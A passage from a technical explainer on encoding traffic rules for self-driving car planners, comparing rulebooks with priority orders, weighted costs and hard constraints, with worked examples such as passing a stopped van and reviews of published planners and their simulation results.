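where the minimum covers only the moments when there is a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Suppose the required gap stays at 25.7 m while the actual gap goes from 30 m to 27, 22 and then 28 m. The margins are 4.3, 1.3, −3.7 and 2.3 m, so the robustness is −3.7 m. The designer can use the shortfall of 3.7 m as the measure of violation.

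Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so a car that is 3.7 m too close for an instant scores the same as one that stays that close for ten minutes. Xiao and colleagues object that such scores are also not differentiable and are therefore unsuitable for computing steering and braking commands with realistic vehicle dynamics. They instead give each rule three measures: one for a single instant, one for the whole trajectory with respect to a single road user, and one that combines all road users. The designer can combine the values by taking their maximum, adding them up or integrating them over time.

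Rules for intersections can use distances in the same way. Censi and colleagues penalise late lane changes by $\max(0,D_{lc}-d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the intersection when the car crosses the lane boundary and $D_{lc}$ is the distance beyond which a lane change is not penalised. If $D_{lc}$ is 50 m, a lane change 35 m before the intersection has a violation of 15 m.

### Exceptions, priorities and waivers

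Suppose the rule for the car behind the stopped van is "never drive on or over the solid line". An engineer can let this rule give way by writing an *exception* into it:

$$\Box\big(\neg\text{over line}\ \vee\ \text{lane blocked}\big).$$

A rule can include its own exception, such as "the car must stay off the line unless something blocks its lane." While the lane is blocked, crossing the line is not a violation, so the rule does not limit how far the car crosses or how long it stays across. The engineer also has to foresee every situation that deserves an exception. For instance, a motorway rule on following distance needs an exception for the seconds after another driver cuts in.

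A *priority* leaves the wording of the rule unchanged, so crossing the line is still a violation. The planner accepts this violation to avoid breaking a more important rule, such as one against staying blocked. It still measures the violation, so it looks for a trajectory that passes the van and spends little time over the line.

A *waiver* suspends a rule from outside the rule system. For example, a police officer who waves traffic across the line suspends the rule for drivers there, without changing its formula or ranking. The software therefore needs an input for the waiver, a limit on how far it extends, and a condition that ends it. Who may grant a waiver is both a legal and a technical question.

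After a crash, the record an investigator found would depend on how the rule had been relaxed. If an exception applied, the record would show no violation. If a more important rule took priority, it would show a violation and the rule that justified it. If the rule was waived, the investigator could rely on the waiver only as far as the evidence showed that someone with authority gave it.

### What a rulebook is

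Once there are more than a few rules, their priorities need a precise definition. Censi and colleagues provide one with the *rulebook*, which ranks *realisations*. A realisation is a complete account of how a scene plays out, including the movements of all other road users. A rule is a function $r$ that assigns each realisation $x$ a number $r(x)\ge 0$, where zero means full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of rules $R$ together with a *pre-order* of their importance. In a pre-order, every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

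Two rules in a pre-order can be ranked, tied or left unranked. In the examples from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, staying in the drivable area ties with respecting the lane direction, and the safety of property and the safety of animals may be left unranked relative to each other.

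A realisation $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

$$\text{for every } r\in R \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{there is an } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y).$$

A realisation $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ is worse, $x$ is better on some more important rule. It is strictly better if $y$ is not also at least as good as $x$. A realisation is *undominated* if no other is strictly better. Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is a pre-order, so it can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If every pair of rules is ranked, the relation becomes the *lexicographic order*, which compares realisations by the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties.

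A rulebook still gives an answer when every trajectory ends in a collision, whereas an optimiser with a hard collision constraint does not. Censi and colleagues designed it this way because the car has to do something. The top rule is therefore not a hard constraint. The planner never breaks it to satisfy a lower rule, but will break it if every available trajectory does.

### Four rules, two of them unranked

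Censi and colleagues consider four trajectories and four rules in a case much like the stopped van, except that the obstacle leaves just enough room to pass inside the lane.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stops at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| *b*: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| *c*: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
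| *d*: crosses it and takes a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage is the most important rule and path length the least. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and the rulebook leaves them unranked.

Trajectory *a* has the shortest path, but *b* and *c* are both strictly better because they do better on blockage, which outranks every other rule. Trajectory *c* is also better than *d*, since the two are equal on the first three rules and *c* has the shorter path. Between *b* and *c*, *b* is worse on clearance and *c* is worse on lane keeping. Only blockage ranks above either of those rules, and *b* and *c* are equal on it. Neither is therefore at least as good as the other, so both remain undominated and the planner may choose either.

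If the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst becomes *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. If clearance ranks higher, it becomes *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. In planning tests for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, the path stayed in its lane under the first ranking and crossed the lane boundary under the second. The car behind the badly parked vehicle in Singapore would behave the same way under each ranking.

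### Dividing the order between regulator and manufacturer

A rulebook can leave some rules unranked, so a regulator can set some priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues identify three changes a manufacturer can make to a rulebook without reversing any of its strict preferences between trajectories. The manufacturer can rank two rules that were unranked, merge tied rules into a single number (such as a weighted sum with positive weights), or add a new rule below all the others. Slutsky, one of the rulebook's inventors, gives an example in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*. If the law puts avoiding harm to people and property first, a manufacturer may decide whether staying in lane matters more than staying away from the kerb, as long as both rank below avoiding harm.

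New rules are safe to add only at the bottom of the ranking, so a city that wants a new school-bus rule to rank above passenger comfort has to revise the existing order and may reverse earlier preferences. The ranking also does not specify how to measure violations, so two manufacturers could give the speed limit the same rank, choose different measures from nuTonomy's list, and produce cars that overtake quite differently. A regulator who wants to control how the cars behave has to specify the measures too.

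The choice of priorities can affect who gets hurt. In one of Censi and colleagues' tests, the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared in the planner's model of the road. They were about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and moving slowly towards the car. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which avoided blame but made the impact faster. The researchers had capped braking at 3.5 m/s² to make a collision unavoidable. At 7 m/s², which a dry road allows, the car could have stopped in less than 7 m.

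Censi and colleagues conclude that national or global regulation, not engineers, should set such priorities after public debate, at least those concerning safety and liability. In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. The team estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups.

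### Searching for the smallest violation

A rulebook compares trajectories, but a planner has to find them. *Minimum-violation planning* searches for a trajectory that reaches a goal while breaking the rules as little as possible. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) presents an early version for goals that a car can reach only by breaking some rule.

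The method of Wongpiromsarn and colleagues picks random positions and headings for the car and connects nearby ones with short stretches of drivable path. It records which rules each stretch breaks and by how much. A graph search then finds the route to the goal that least violates the most important rules. It breaks ties by comparing violations of the next most important group, and so on, and finally by travel time. Earlier versions translated the rules into a finite automaton, a kind of state diagram, whose size grew exponentially with the length of the rules. The newer method evaluates the rule formulas directly on each stretch, so its computing time grows no faster than that of an ordinary path planner.

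In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the rule against collisions had the highest priority, followed by the rule against leaving the road. The clearance and lane-keeping rules shared third place with equal weights. After 40 rounds of 20 new samples each, the best route had no collision and never left the road, but it broke the lane or clearance rule for 11.9 of its 35.5 units of time.

The search considers only routes that reach the goal, here a point beyond the stationary vehicle, so it can never return a plan to wait behind that vehicle unless the designer adds a stop there to the list of goals. If every route it finds leads to a collision, it returns the least bad one. The proof that its result approaches the best possible trajectory does not hold for rules that refer to the next step, such as the red-light formula. The best route can also become the worst a moment later if traffic changes,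 for example if the stationary vehicle sets off while the car is overtaking it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues recall that a similar situation led to a collision between the Cornell and MIT cars in the Urban Challenge.

In February 2026 Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli published a fuller theory, *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*. It shows that, when nothing is uncertain, rulebooks can express both the rules of temporal-logic planning and the objectives and constraints of optimisation-based control. "If a pedestrian is present, always yield" and "minimise travel time" can therefore belong to the same priority order. The theory is also meant to identify all the undominated plans, so that an engineer or a court can check whether the plan a car chose is among them.

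Wongpiromsarn explains that efficient synthesis scores violations so that the score for two stretches of driving is the sum of their separate scores, which lets the algorithm solve the problem piece by piece. Time above the speed limit has this property, but time multiplied by the largest excess does not. In a 45 km/h zone, two seconds at 55 km/h and four seconds at 50 km/h score 20 each, but driven one after the other they score 60. STL robustness does not add up either, because it depends only on the worst moment. Designers therefore have to choose between the measure that best fits the law and one that a planner can handle efficiently. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli, 2024) instead converts the ranking into numerical penalties.

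Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that the new algorithms plan efficiently with complex priorities and outperform standard methods in situations where those methods fail. The university's account includes no figures and does not name the standard methods.

### Ranking plans before the outcome is known

The original rulebook ranks complete outcomes, but a planner has to choose before it knows what the pedestrians will do. Wongpiromsarn's follow-up of March 2026 therefore gives each rule a measure of risk $\rho$, such as the expected or the worst-case violation, and a threshold $\gamma$ for how much risk is acceptable. The planner then compares trajectories $\tau$ by

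$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau)=\max\{\rho(r_\tau)-\gamma,\,0\},$$

where $r_\tau$ is the uncertain violation that results from $\tau$. Without the threshold, a minute difference in collision risk would outweigh any difference in the lower rules.

In her example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. The highest-priority rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and a violation is measured by the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping comes second, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort, with no ranking between them. If the car keeps its speed, a pedestrian steps out with a probability of 0.1%, which gives an expected violation of 0.225. If it slows gently at 1 m/s², some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross, and the probability rises to 1%. The impact would be milder, but the expected violation rises to 1.75, nearly eight times as high.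 The worst-case measure favours slowing down instead, because it depends only on the severity of the impact.

The car could also brake at 4.5 m/s² and stop just in time, or move over by a metre, and either would remove the collision risk. Hard braking is the better choice if the lane-keeping threshold is below one metre, and moving over is better if it is higher. But if the designer accepts a 0.1% probability of a collision, the best trajectory is to drive on at full speed. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that a law that ranks pedestrians first without setting a risk threshold still lets the manufacturer choose among these three responses.

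### Rulebooks in safety analysis

ISO 21448, an international standard on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers hazards that can arise when no component is faulty. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard addresses unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are either gaps in the specification or limits in the system's performance. Developers must look for gaps in the specification, but the standard offers no guidance on how to specify the intended behaviour, according to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*.

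*Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rulebook as the specification of intended driving behavior. An investigator can use it to tell whether a hazard came from an insufficient specification or from insufficient perception or planning software. If the car caused the hazard while driving the trajectory that the rulebook ranks best, the rulebook has a gap. If the rulebook ranks a safer available trajectory higher, the specification was adequate and the software fell short.

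Xiao and colleagues' pass-or-fail test makes this kind of comparison, rejecting a trajectory if an offline controller can find another that violates the ranked rules less. However, the controller knows in advance how every other road user will move, so the test can fail a car for not foreseeing what no driver could have foreseen.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) lists rulebooks among the methods that support work under the standard, but Collin and colleagues present verification and validation only as a potential use of rulebooks.

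### What resists formalisation

An engineer can replace vague wording, such as the Highway Code's advice on returning to the left, with a number that the planner can follow exactly, but a court may later decide that the number was wrong.

Local custom is harder to handle because it may contradict the law. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a limit of 65 mph on which most people drive at 80, so either obeying the limit or keeping up with traffic may increase the risk of a crash. In Boston, a planner must expect the "Massachusetts left", in which drivers turn across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some values, such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle, from local driving data. They argue that this can never compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules still rank highest. But this ranking protects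 less than it appears to, because a collision rule that measures impact energy gives a score of zero to any trajectory without contact. A car that has learned to pass cyclists with 20 cm to spare would satisfy that rule, even though it could hit a cyclist who wobbled.

Other rules depend on understanding the scene. In the overtaking simulation of Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the program had the outline of the stationary vehicle and could calculate whether the car was too close. On a real road, the planner also has to determine whether the van ahead is parked or waiting in a queue. The two can look identical from behind, but only a parked van is a good reason to cross the solid line. The formula can't settle this because it takes "lane blocked" as an input, which in a learned system usually comes from a neural network.

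## Hard limits, rankings and weighted costs compared

The car behind the stopped van can wait for the van to leave (Plan A), cross the solid line at once and pass the oncoming car too closely (Plan B), or let the oncoming car go by and then cross (Plan C). Planners commonly give each plan a single cost, a weighted sum of everything the designer wants to avoid, and follow the plan with the lowest cost. In this example, each metre of missing clearance adds 100 points, each second over the line adds 5 and each second of delay adds 1. These weights and the measurements below are illustrative.

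| Plan | Missing clearance | Time over the line | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 0 s | 60 s | 60 |
| B | 0.1 m | 4 s | 0 s | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| C | 0 m | 4 s | 12 s | 20 + 12 = 32 |

Plan B has the lowest total, so the car pulls out in front of the oncoming traffic. Raising the weight on clearance to 1,000 points per metre brings B's total to 120, and the planner chooses C instead. But if the oncoming car is a little further to the side, so that B falls only 1 cm short of the required clearance, B's total is 30 and the planner chooses B again.

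In general, B beats C whenever the missing clearance multiplied by its weight is less than C's 12-point penalty for waiting. A weight of 1,000 therefore lets the car give up at most 1.2 cm here, which poses little danger. But this amount depends on the other penalties, so the car passes other vehicles more closely the longer it would otherwise have to wait. If the van is there for the afternoon and a stream of oncoming cars would hold up Plan C for five minutes, the same weight lets the car give up almost 30 cm.

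If the planner strictly ranks clearance first, then the line, then delay, it rejects Plan B because only A and C keep the full clearance. It then chooses A over C because A never crosses the line. Delay would count only if plans tied on both clearance and the line, so the car would wait an hour for the van. If the designer ranks delay above the line, the planner chooses C, but the car will then also cross solid lines elsewhere to save a single second.

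A third design makes clearance a hard constraint and weights only the line and the delay. This rules out plan B, and plan C beats plan A because it has fewer points, 32 against 60.

| How the planner chooses | B misses 10 cm | B misses 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 100 per metre of clearance | B | B |
| Weighted sum, 1,000 per metre of clearance | C | B |
| Strict ranking: clearance, line, delay | A | A |
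| Hard clearance limit, weights on line and delay | C | C |

The result in the last row still depends on a weight. If the penalty for each second over the line were more than 12 points, C would have a higher total penalty than A, and the car would stay behind the van. A badly chosen weight in this design can leave the car stuck or make it cross the line too readily, but it cannot make the car pass closer than the hard limit allows.

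### When a penalty is exact

How a penalty grows matters as well as how large its weight is. Suppose an optimiser has to minimise $(x-2)^2$ subject to $x\le 1$. Without the limit it would choose $x=2$, and with the limit it chooses $x=1$. A designer who wants to avoid hard constraints can replace the limit with a linear penalty or a quadratic one:

$$(x-2)^2+\rho\max(x-1,0)\qquad\text{or}\qquad(x-2)^2+\rho\max(x-1,0)^2 .$$

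Just past $x=1$, the first term falls at a rate of 2 per unit of $x$. The linear penalty rises at a rate equal to its weight $\rho$, so for any $\rho$ above 2, the total increases past the limit and the minimum is exactly $x=1$. With $\rho=1$, the minimum is at $x=1.5$. Mathematicians call such a penalty *exact* because, above some finite weight, it gives the same answer as the hard constraint.

The quadratic penalty has a slope of zero at the limit, so its minimum always lies beyond it, at

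$$x=1+\frac{1}{1+\rho},$$

which is about 1.01 for a weight of 100 and 1.0001 for a weight of 10,000. No finite weight brings it to 1.

Even with a linear penalty, the weight needed to prevent a breach depends on how much the planner can gain from each unit of breach, and this changes from one scene to the next. In the blocked lane, where the clearance penalty was linear, plan C needed a weight above 120 per metre to beat plan B when B fell 10 cm short of the required clearance, and above 1,200 per metre when B fell 1 cm short. The designer has to fix the weight before the drive, without knowing which of these scenes the car will meet.

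### Finite weights that reproduce a ranking

A weighted sum agrees with a strict ranking if, for every rule, the smallest difference that counts on that rule costs more than all the lower rules together could save. This is easy to arrange when each rule is simply kept or broken. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula for it. With $N$ rules in order of importance, a plan earns the reward

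$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{N-i+1}\,\mathrm{step}(\rho_i)+\frac{1}{N}\rho_i\right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the robustness of rule $i$, positive if the plan keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The step function is 1 when the plan keeps the rule and 0 when it doesn't. The theorem requires $a>2$ and robustness values between $-a/2$ and $a/2$.

For three rules and $a=2.01$, keeping the rules earns about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points. The top rule is worth 2.07 points more than the other two together. The second part of the formula, which averages the robustness values, can change the difference between two plans by at most 2.01, so it cannot reverse the ranking.

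If the third rule in the blocked lane is to wait no longer than 30 seconds, Plan A scores about 12.2 points, C 10.1 and B 2.0, not counting the small averages. The weights reproduce the ranking, so the car waits behind the van.

Checking every combination of kept and broken rules could require $2^N$ optimisations for $N$ rules, but Veer and colleagues' method needs only two. The first picks the best of 7,776 coarse trajectories, and the second refines it. The refinement replaces the step function with a steep curve that a gradient-based optimiser can follow, so the theorem holds there only approximately. The planner produced seven to ten plans per second on a desktop computer.

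The formula is less reliable when two plans break the same rules. Suppose both break the clearance and line rules. One plan has robustness values of −0.1 for clearance and −0.9 for the line, and the other has −0.4 and −0.3. The second plan has the better average, even though it comes closer to the other car. Penlington and colleagues prove that the formula can fail in this way. They also show a second problem in simulation. A car has finished overtaking but is still in the opposing lane, and it has to leave the centre of that lane to return to its own. Driving straight on breaks one rule fewer, so the planner that used the formula of Veer and colleagues stayed there.

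Penlington and colleagues keep the size of each violation. For the three rules of the blocked lane, their cost is

$$f=\lambda^3\cdot\text{clearance}+\lambda^2\cdot\text{line}+\lambda\cdot\text{delay}.$$

When B misses by 1 cm, C has the lower cost once $\lambda$ exceeds about 35. When B misses by 1 mm, $\lambda$ has to exceed 110. For any given pair of plans, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the cost agree with the ranking, but no single finite value works for all pairs. This follows from a 1954 result by the economist Gérard Debreu that no single score can represent a strict ranking of two or more continuously varying quantities.

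Penlington and colleagues reply that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the difficulty has no practical effect. The weights may still become unmanageable. Suppose the planner prioritises, in order, clearance measured to the nearest centimetre, time over the line measured to the nearest tenth of a second up to one minute, and delay up to ten minutes. If the penalty for a second of delay is 1 point, the penalty must be more than 6,000 for a second over the line and more than 36 million for a metre of lost clearance. A rulebook with a dozen priority groups, each weighted a thousand times as heavily as the next, would need a top weight $10^{33}$ times the lowest, while ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits.

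Penlington and colleagues' planners start with a small $\lambda$ and raise it during the optimisation. In simulation, a pedestrian stepped onto the road and froze. At 50 km/h the car could not stop in time and steered around the pedestrian through the opposing lane, while at 18 km/h it stopped in its own lane. In the overtaking case it returned to its own lane. The tests covered only a few staged scenes, with a planning horizon of 1.5 seconds. Penlington and colleagues warn that large multipliers may make the computation unstable, and they assume that a usable finite $\lambda$ exists but do not prove it.

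### Four tiers of weights in 150 simulated scenarios

Hajieghrary and colleagues at TORC Robotics tested large finite weights in a wider range of traffic. Their controller, W-SQP, plans three seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. It sorts nine kinds of constraint into four tiers, and each tier has one slack variable per time step.

| Tier | Weight on squared slack | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
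| 1, safety | 100,000,000 | distance to other road users, road edge |
| 2, regulation | 100,000 | speed limit, traffic lights, staying near the route |
| 3, comfort | 100 | braking, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), sideways acceleration |
| 4, efficiency | 1 | following distance |

Only the bounds on acceleration, steering and speed (0 to 30 m/s) are hard limits. The gap to the car in front, which other designs treat as a collision limit, has the lowest weight.

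The team took the 150 scenarios, each about 19 seconds long, from recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, favouring busy and complex scenes. Simulated drivers reacted to the car, and the controller received the true positions of everything around it, so the test did not include sensor errors.

The controller relaxed the route constraint on about 17% of steps, the road edge on 4.9%, the collision distance on 2.5% and the speed limit on 1.6%. These percentages cannot show whether the controller respected the priority tiers, because they also depend on how often a scene made each constraint hard to satisfy. Hajieghrary and colleagues take them as evidence that the priorities worked, and describe the route as a low-priority constraint. However, the route is in the same tier as the speed limit, and the controller relaxed the road edge, one tier higher, three times as often as the speed limit.

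The weights themselves are hard to compare because the constraints have different units. The collision constraint uses squared distances and a buffer of 3 m, while the road-edge constraint uses plain metres. In any one time step:

- coming 1 cm inside the collision buffer produces a slack of 0.06 and costs about 360,000 points;
- going 1 cm past the road-edge limit produces a slack of 0.01 and costs 10,000 points;
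- exceeding the speed limit by 2 m/s produces a slack of 2 and costs 400,000 points, although speed is in a lower tier.

Because the constraints in a tier share one slack, violating one also loosens the others. If another vehicle is 8.5 cm inside the buffer, the slack is already about 0.5, so the car can go half a metre past the road-edge limit in the same time step with no extra penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge the mixed units and suggest dividing each constraint by its own threshold.

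Each solve had 100 milliseconds available. The median solve took 28 milliseconds, but 1% took more than a second and the slowest took 5.7 seconds. About 0.6% of solves failed, and in those cases the car braked gently. With a time limit of 90 milliseconds, the slowest solve took 104 milliseconds and about 12% stopped early.

An unfinished plan may describe motion the vehicle can't make. In a separate run of 50 scenarios, the next position in the worst unfinished plan was 15.5 m from where the vehicle model predicted. Passing the first command through the vehicle model makes the movement physically possible but doesn't restore any clearance the plan lacked. All these times come from a workstation, and the team hasn't yet tested the controller on a vehicle's computer.

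To score the driving, the team compared W-SQP with a replay of the recorded human drive. On 16 safety and traffic rules, average compliance was 93.6% for W-SQP and 93.7% for the human. Two simpler planners scored 91.8% and 91.5%. The near-tie with the human conceals losses on individual rules:

| Rule | Human replay | W-SQP |
|---|---|---|
| Keep off non-traversable surfaces | 99.98% | 97.12% |
| Stay on the drivable surface | 100.00% | 97.94% |
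| Keep to the speed limit | 99.50% | 97.25% |
| Keep out of the bike lane | 99.04% | 98.08% |
| Keep a safe following distance | 85.93% | 88.53% |

The three largest losses came from the half of the scenarios in which the controller strayed furthest from the human's path. Averaging lets a better following distance offset leaving the road, even though the controller ranks following distance three tiers below the road edge. The choice of rules also affects the result. On these 16 rules, W-SQP beat the human in 34 scenarios and lost in 30. When the team averaged all 25 rules in its evaluator, including two that measure likeness to the human drive, W-SQP won 32 and lost 44.

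The evaluator belongs to the same rulebook framework as the controller, so this isn't an independent test. Twelve of its 25 rules, including those for stop signs and for yielding at crosswalks, have no counterpart in the controller. The evaluator also counts a rule as followed at every moment when the rule doesn't apply. The percentages can therefore be used to compare two drivers in the same scenes, but they aren't safety rates, and even the human driver scored only 55% on sideways clearance.

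The best evidence for the tiers is an experiment in which the team set all four weights to the same value. With every weight at 10,000, compliance on the 16 rules was 0.91 percentage points below the human's, compared with 0.04 points below for the tiered version. Raising every weight to 100 million did not help, as compliance was then 1.03 points below the human's. But the 95% confidence interval for the tiered version runs from 1.07 points below the human to 0.52 points above, which includes both of the other results. The experiment therefore suggests that separating the weights helps, but less strongly than the averages imply.

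### A cap on acceleration and a pedestrian in the road

A planner with few hard constraints can still have the wrong ones. W-SQP limits braking to 5 m/s², which Hajieghrary and colleagues call a physical bound. That may suit some heavy vehicles, but a car on dry asphalt can brake at almost 8 m/s². From 15 m/s, a car limited to 5 m/s² needs 22.5 m to stop instead of about 14 m. Just before execution, the controller also limits sideways acceleration to 2.8 m/s², which is well below what tyres allow on a dry road and restricts how sharply the vehicle can swerve.

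*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) examines a conflict between an acceleration cap and a pedestrian's safety. A small simulated car drives round a closed track, and a pedestrian sometimes appears at a crosswalk. A network learns from 1,000 expert drives. In an emergency, the expert brakes at a random rate between 2 and 3 m/s². This is sometimes too gentle, and the expert hits the pedestrian in 18% of runs.

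The researchers place two constraints on the network during training. Total acceleration may not exceed 2.5 m/s², and when a pedestrian is visible at distance $d$, a car at speed $v$ must brake at $v^2/(2d)$ or harder. At 1.9 m/s with a pedestrian 0.6 m away, the second constraint requires braking at 3 m/s², so the network cannot satisfy both.

Their training method, the *augmented Lagrangian*, corrects the weakness of the quadratic penalty. After each round, it measures the remaining breach and adds a linear penalty proportional to it for the next round. In the example with $x\le 1$ and a weight of 100, the first round gives $x=1.0099$. The breach of 0.0099 adds a linear penalty of 1.98, and the second round gives $x=1.0001$. With more rounds, the answer approaches the limit without any increase in the weight.

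When the constraints conflict, the ordinary method settles on a compromise. Andrews and colleagues instead give the pedestrian constraint priority by keeping its penalty weight at 15 and shrinking the weight on the acceleration cap from round to round. They prove that training then meets the pedestrian constraint first, keeps the breach of the cap as small as possible, and only then imitates the expert as closely as it can. The proof assumes that the car can meet the pedestrian constraint and that the problem is convex, so every local minimum is also the best overall. Neural networks make the problem non-convex, so the experiment is needed as well.

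| Driver | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Network trained with the acceleration cap only | 31% |
| Network trained with both constraints at equal priority | 14% |
| Network trained with the pedestrian constraint first | 0% |

The network that had only the cap hit more pedestrians than the expert it learned from, because it could not brake hard enough. It also had no pedestrian constraint, so its 31% figure does not isolate the harm done by the cap. The 14% and 0% figures are a clearer comparison, because those two networks had the same constraints and differed only in the priority of those constraints.

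The 2.5 m/s² cap was a designer's choice. The simulated car could brake harder, and the expert often did. The network with the right priority avoided collisions by exceeding the cap. If 2.5 m/s² had been the limit of the tyres, no priority order could have produced the harder braking. A designer who labels a comfort limit as physical therefore prevents the hard braking that the car needs in an emergency. The experiment is a toy with a top starting speed of 1.9 m/s, so its collision rates are weak evidence about real roads.

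### Objections to weights and to the hard/soft split

Engineers objected to weighted sums long before learned planners became common. In *Runtime-Bounded Tunable Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Dolan and Lee cite a planner with thirteen weighted terms and complain that such weights have no intuitive physical meaning. An engineer who changes one cannot easily predict what the car will do or justify the new value.

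Wongpiromsarn makes a more basic objection. She told Iowa State University that a weighted sum allows safety to be traded against other goals, and that raising the weight on safety makes the car more cautious but still allows the trade. The blocked lane case supports her point, since a longer wait led to a closer pass at every weight. She adds that a single number doesn't show what was traded, which makes it hard to see why the car acted as it did.

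This last complaint applies to some weighted planners more than others. W-SQP records how far it relaxed each constraint in every planning cycle, so an investigator can find out whether the car crossed the road edge and by how much. The log needs a separate entry for each constraint because the slack shared across a tier doesn't, on its own, show which constraint was responsible. However, the log cannot provide a priority order that the car was bound to follow.

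A rulebook gives a reason for choosing one plan over another. Wongpiromsarn proves that if another plan does better than an optimal plan on one rule, it must do worse on some other rule that is not lower in priority. If an investigator asks why the car stayed behind the van when Plan C would have saved 48 seconds, the answer is that Plan C crosses the line, and the rule against crossing it ranks above the rule against delay. The investigator may think the ranking foolish, but can see that the car stayed there because of the ranking and not because of a miscalculated weight.

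She also rejects the division into hard and soft constraints. In the university's example, a pedestrian steps out so close to the car that it must either brake and perhaps hit the pedestrian or swerve and perhaps hit an oncoming car. If avoiding harm is a hard constraint, the division gives no guidance about which plan is less bad.

In the same account, Wongpiromsarn calls safety a hard limit that the system should never cross, which seems to contradict this. The two statements are consistent if "hard" means that no gain on a lower-ranked aim can justify a breach, as with the highest-ranked rule in a rulebook.

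Her objection is strongest against a planner that has only constraints and a cost. Most systems with hard limits also have a fallback, usually braking, so the car still acts when the optimiser finds no solution. But a fallback that always brakes will do so even when swerving would be better. A planner can avoid this problem by enforcing the hard limit whenever some plan satisfies it and ranking the violations when none does.

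### The case for soft costs

If all the requirements that could conflict are soft, a solution always exists, even when a child runs into the road. The optimiser may still run out of time before finding one, as W-SQP sometimes did.

Soft costs also save computing time. The standard way to enforce a strict ranking is to solve one problem for each rule. The planner minimises violation of the most important rule, fixes that result as a constraint, and moves to the next. Such cascades can run a thousand times a second in robots whose problems are simple quadratic programs. Driving problems are harder to solve, and Hajieghrary and colleagues rejected this approach because it requires several solves per cycle and makes it harder to reuse the previous answer as a starting point. W-SQP handles all four tiers in one program of 304 variables.

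The third advantage is that weighted costs change gradually. Suppose two plans fall short of the required clearance by 30.0 and 30.1 cm, and the first takes ten minutes longer. A strict ranking selects the first plan because its shortfall is a millimetre smaller, a difference no car's sensors can measure. A tiny change in the measurements may reverse the choice in the next planning cycle. A weighted sum penalises both shortfalls almost equally, so it selects the quicker plan. It can still switch between two very different plans when their costs are close, as with B and C.

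Gu and colleagues make a ranking less sensitive to small differences by dividing each measurement into ranges, called buckets, and treating trajectories in the same bucket as equal, so the next feature decides between them. With buckets of 10 cm, shortfalls of 30.0 and 30.1 cm tie, but shortfalls of 39.9 and 40.1 cm do not, so the ranking is still sensitive at the edges of the buckets. Their planner also discards any trajectory that breaks an absolute limit on a lower-ranked feature, such as sideways acceleration, however well it does on distance to obstacles. If that limit is set for comfort, it can rule out an emergency swerve, just as the acceleration cap ruled out hard braking.

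The risk thresholds in Wongpiromsarn's rulebook have a similar effect. If the line rule ignores the first five seconds of a crossing, Plan C's four seconds count as zero. Plans A and C then tie on both clearance and the line rule, and the car passes the van because Plan C has less delay. The strict ranking gives the same answer as the hard clearance limit, without an exception in the line rule.

An allowance on clearance is riskier. If the planner ignores shortfalls of up to 2 cm, Plan B, which is 1 cm short, ties on the first two rules and is chosen for its shorter delay. But the allowance limits the loss of clearance to 2 cm however long the wait, as long as some plan stays within it. Under a weight, the loss can grow with the wait, and at a weight of 1,000 the planner would give up almost 30 cm to avoid waiting five minutes.

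Designers can also combine all of these methods in one rulebook. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), a weighted sum is the special case in which all rules have equal rank. Equal rank alone would not settle the choice between B and C, since B is worse on clearance and C is worse on delay, so the choice depends on the weights.

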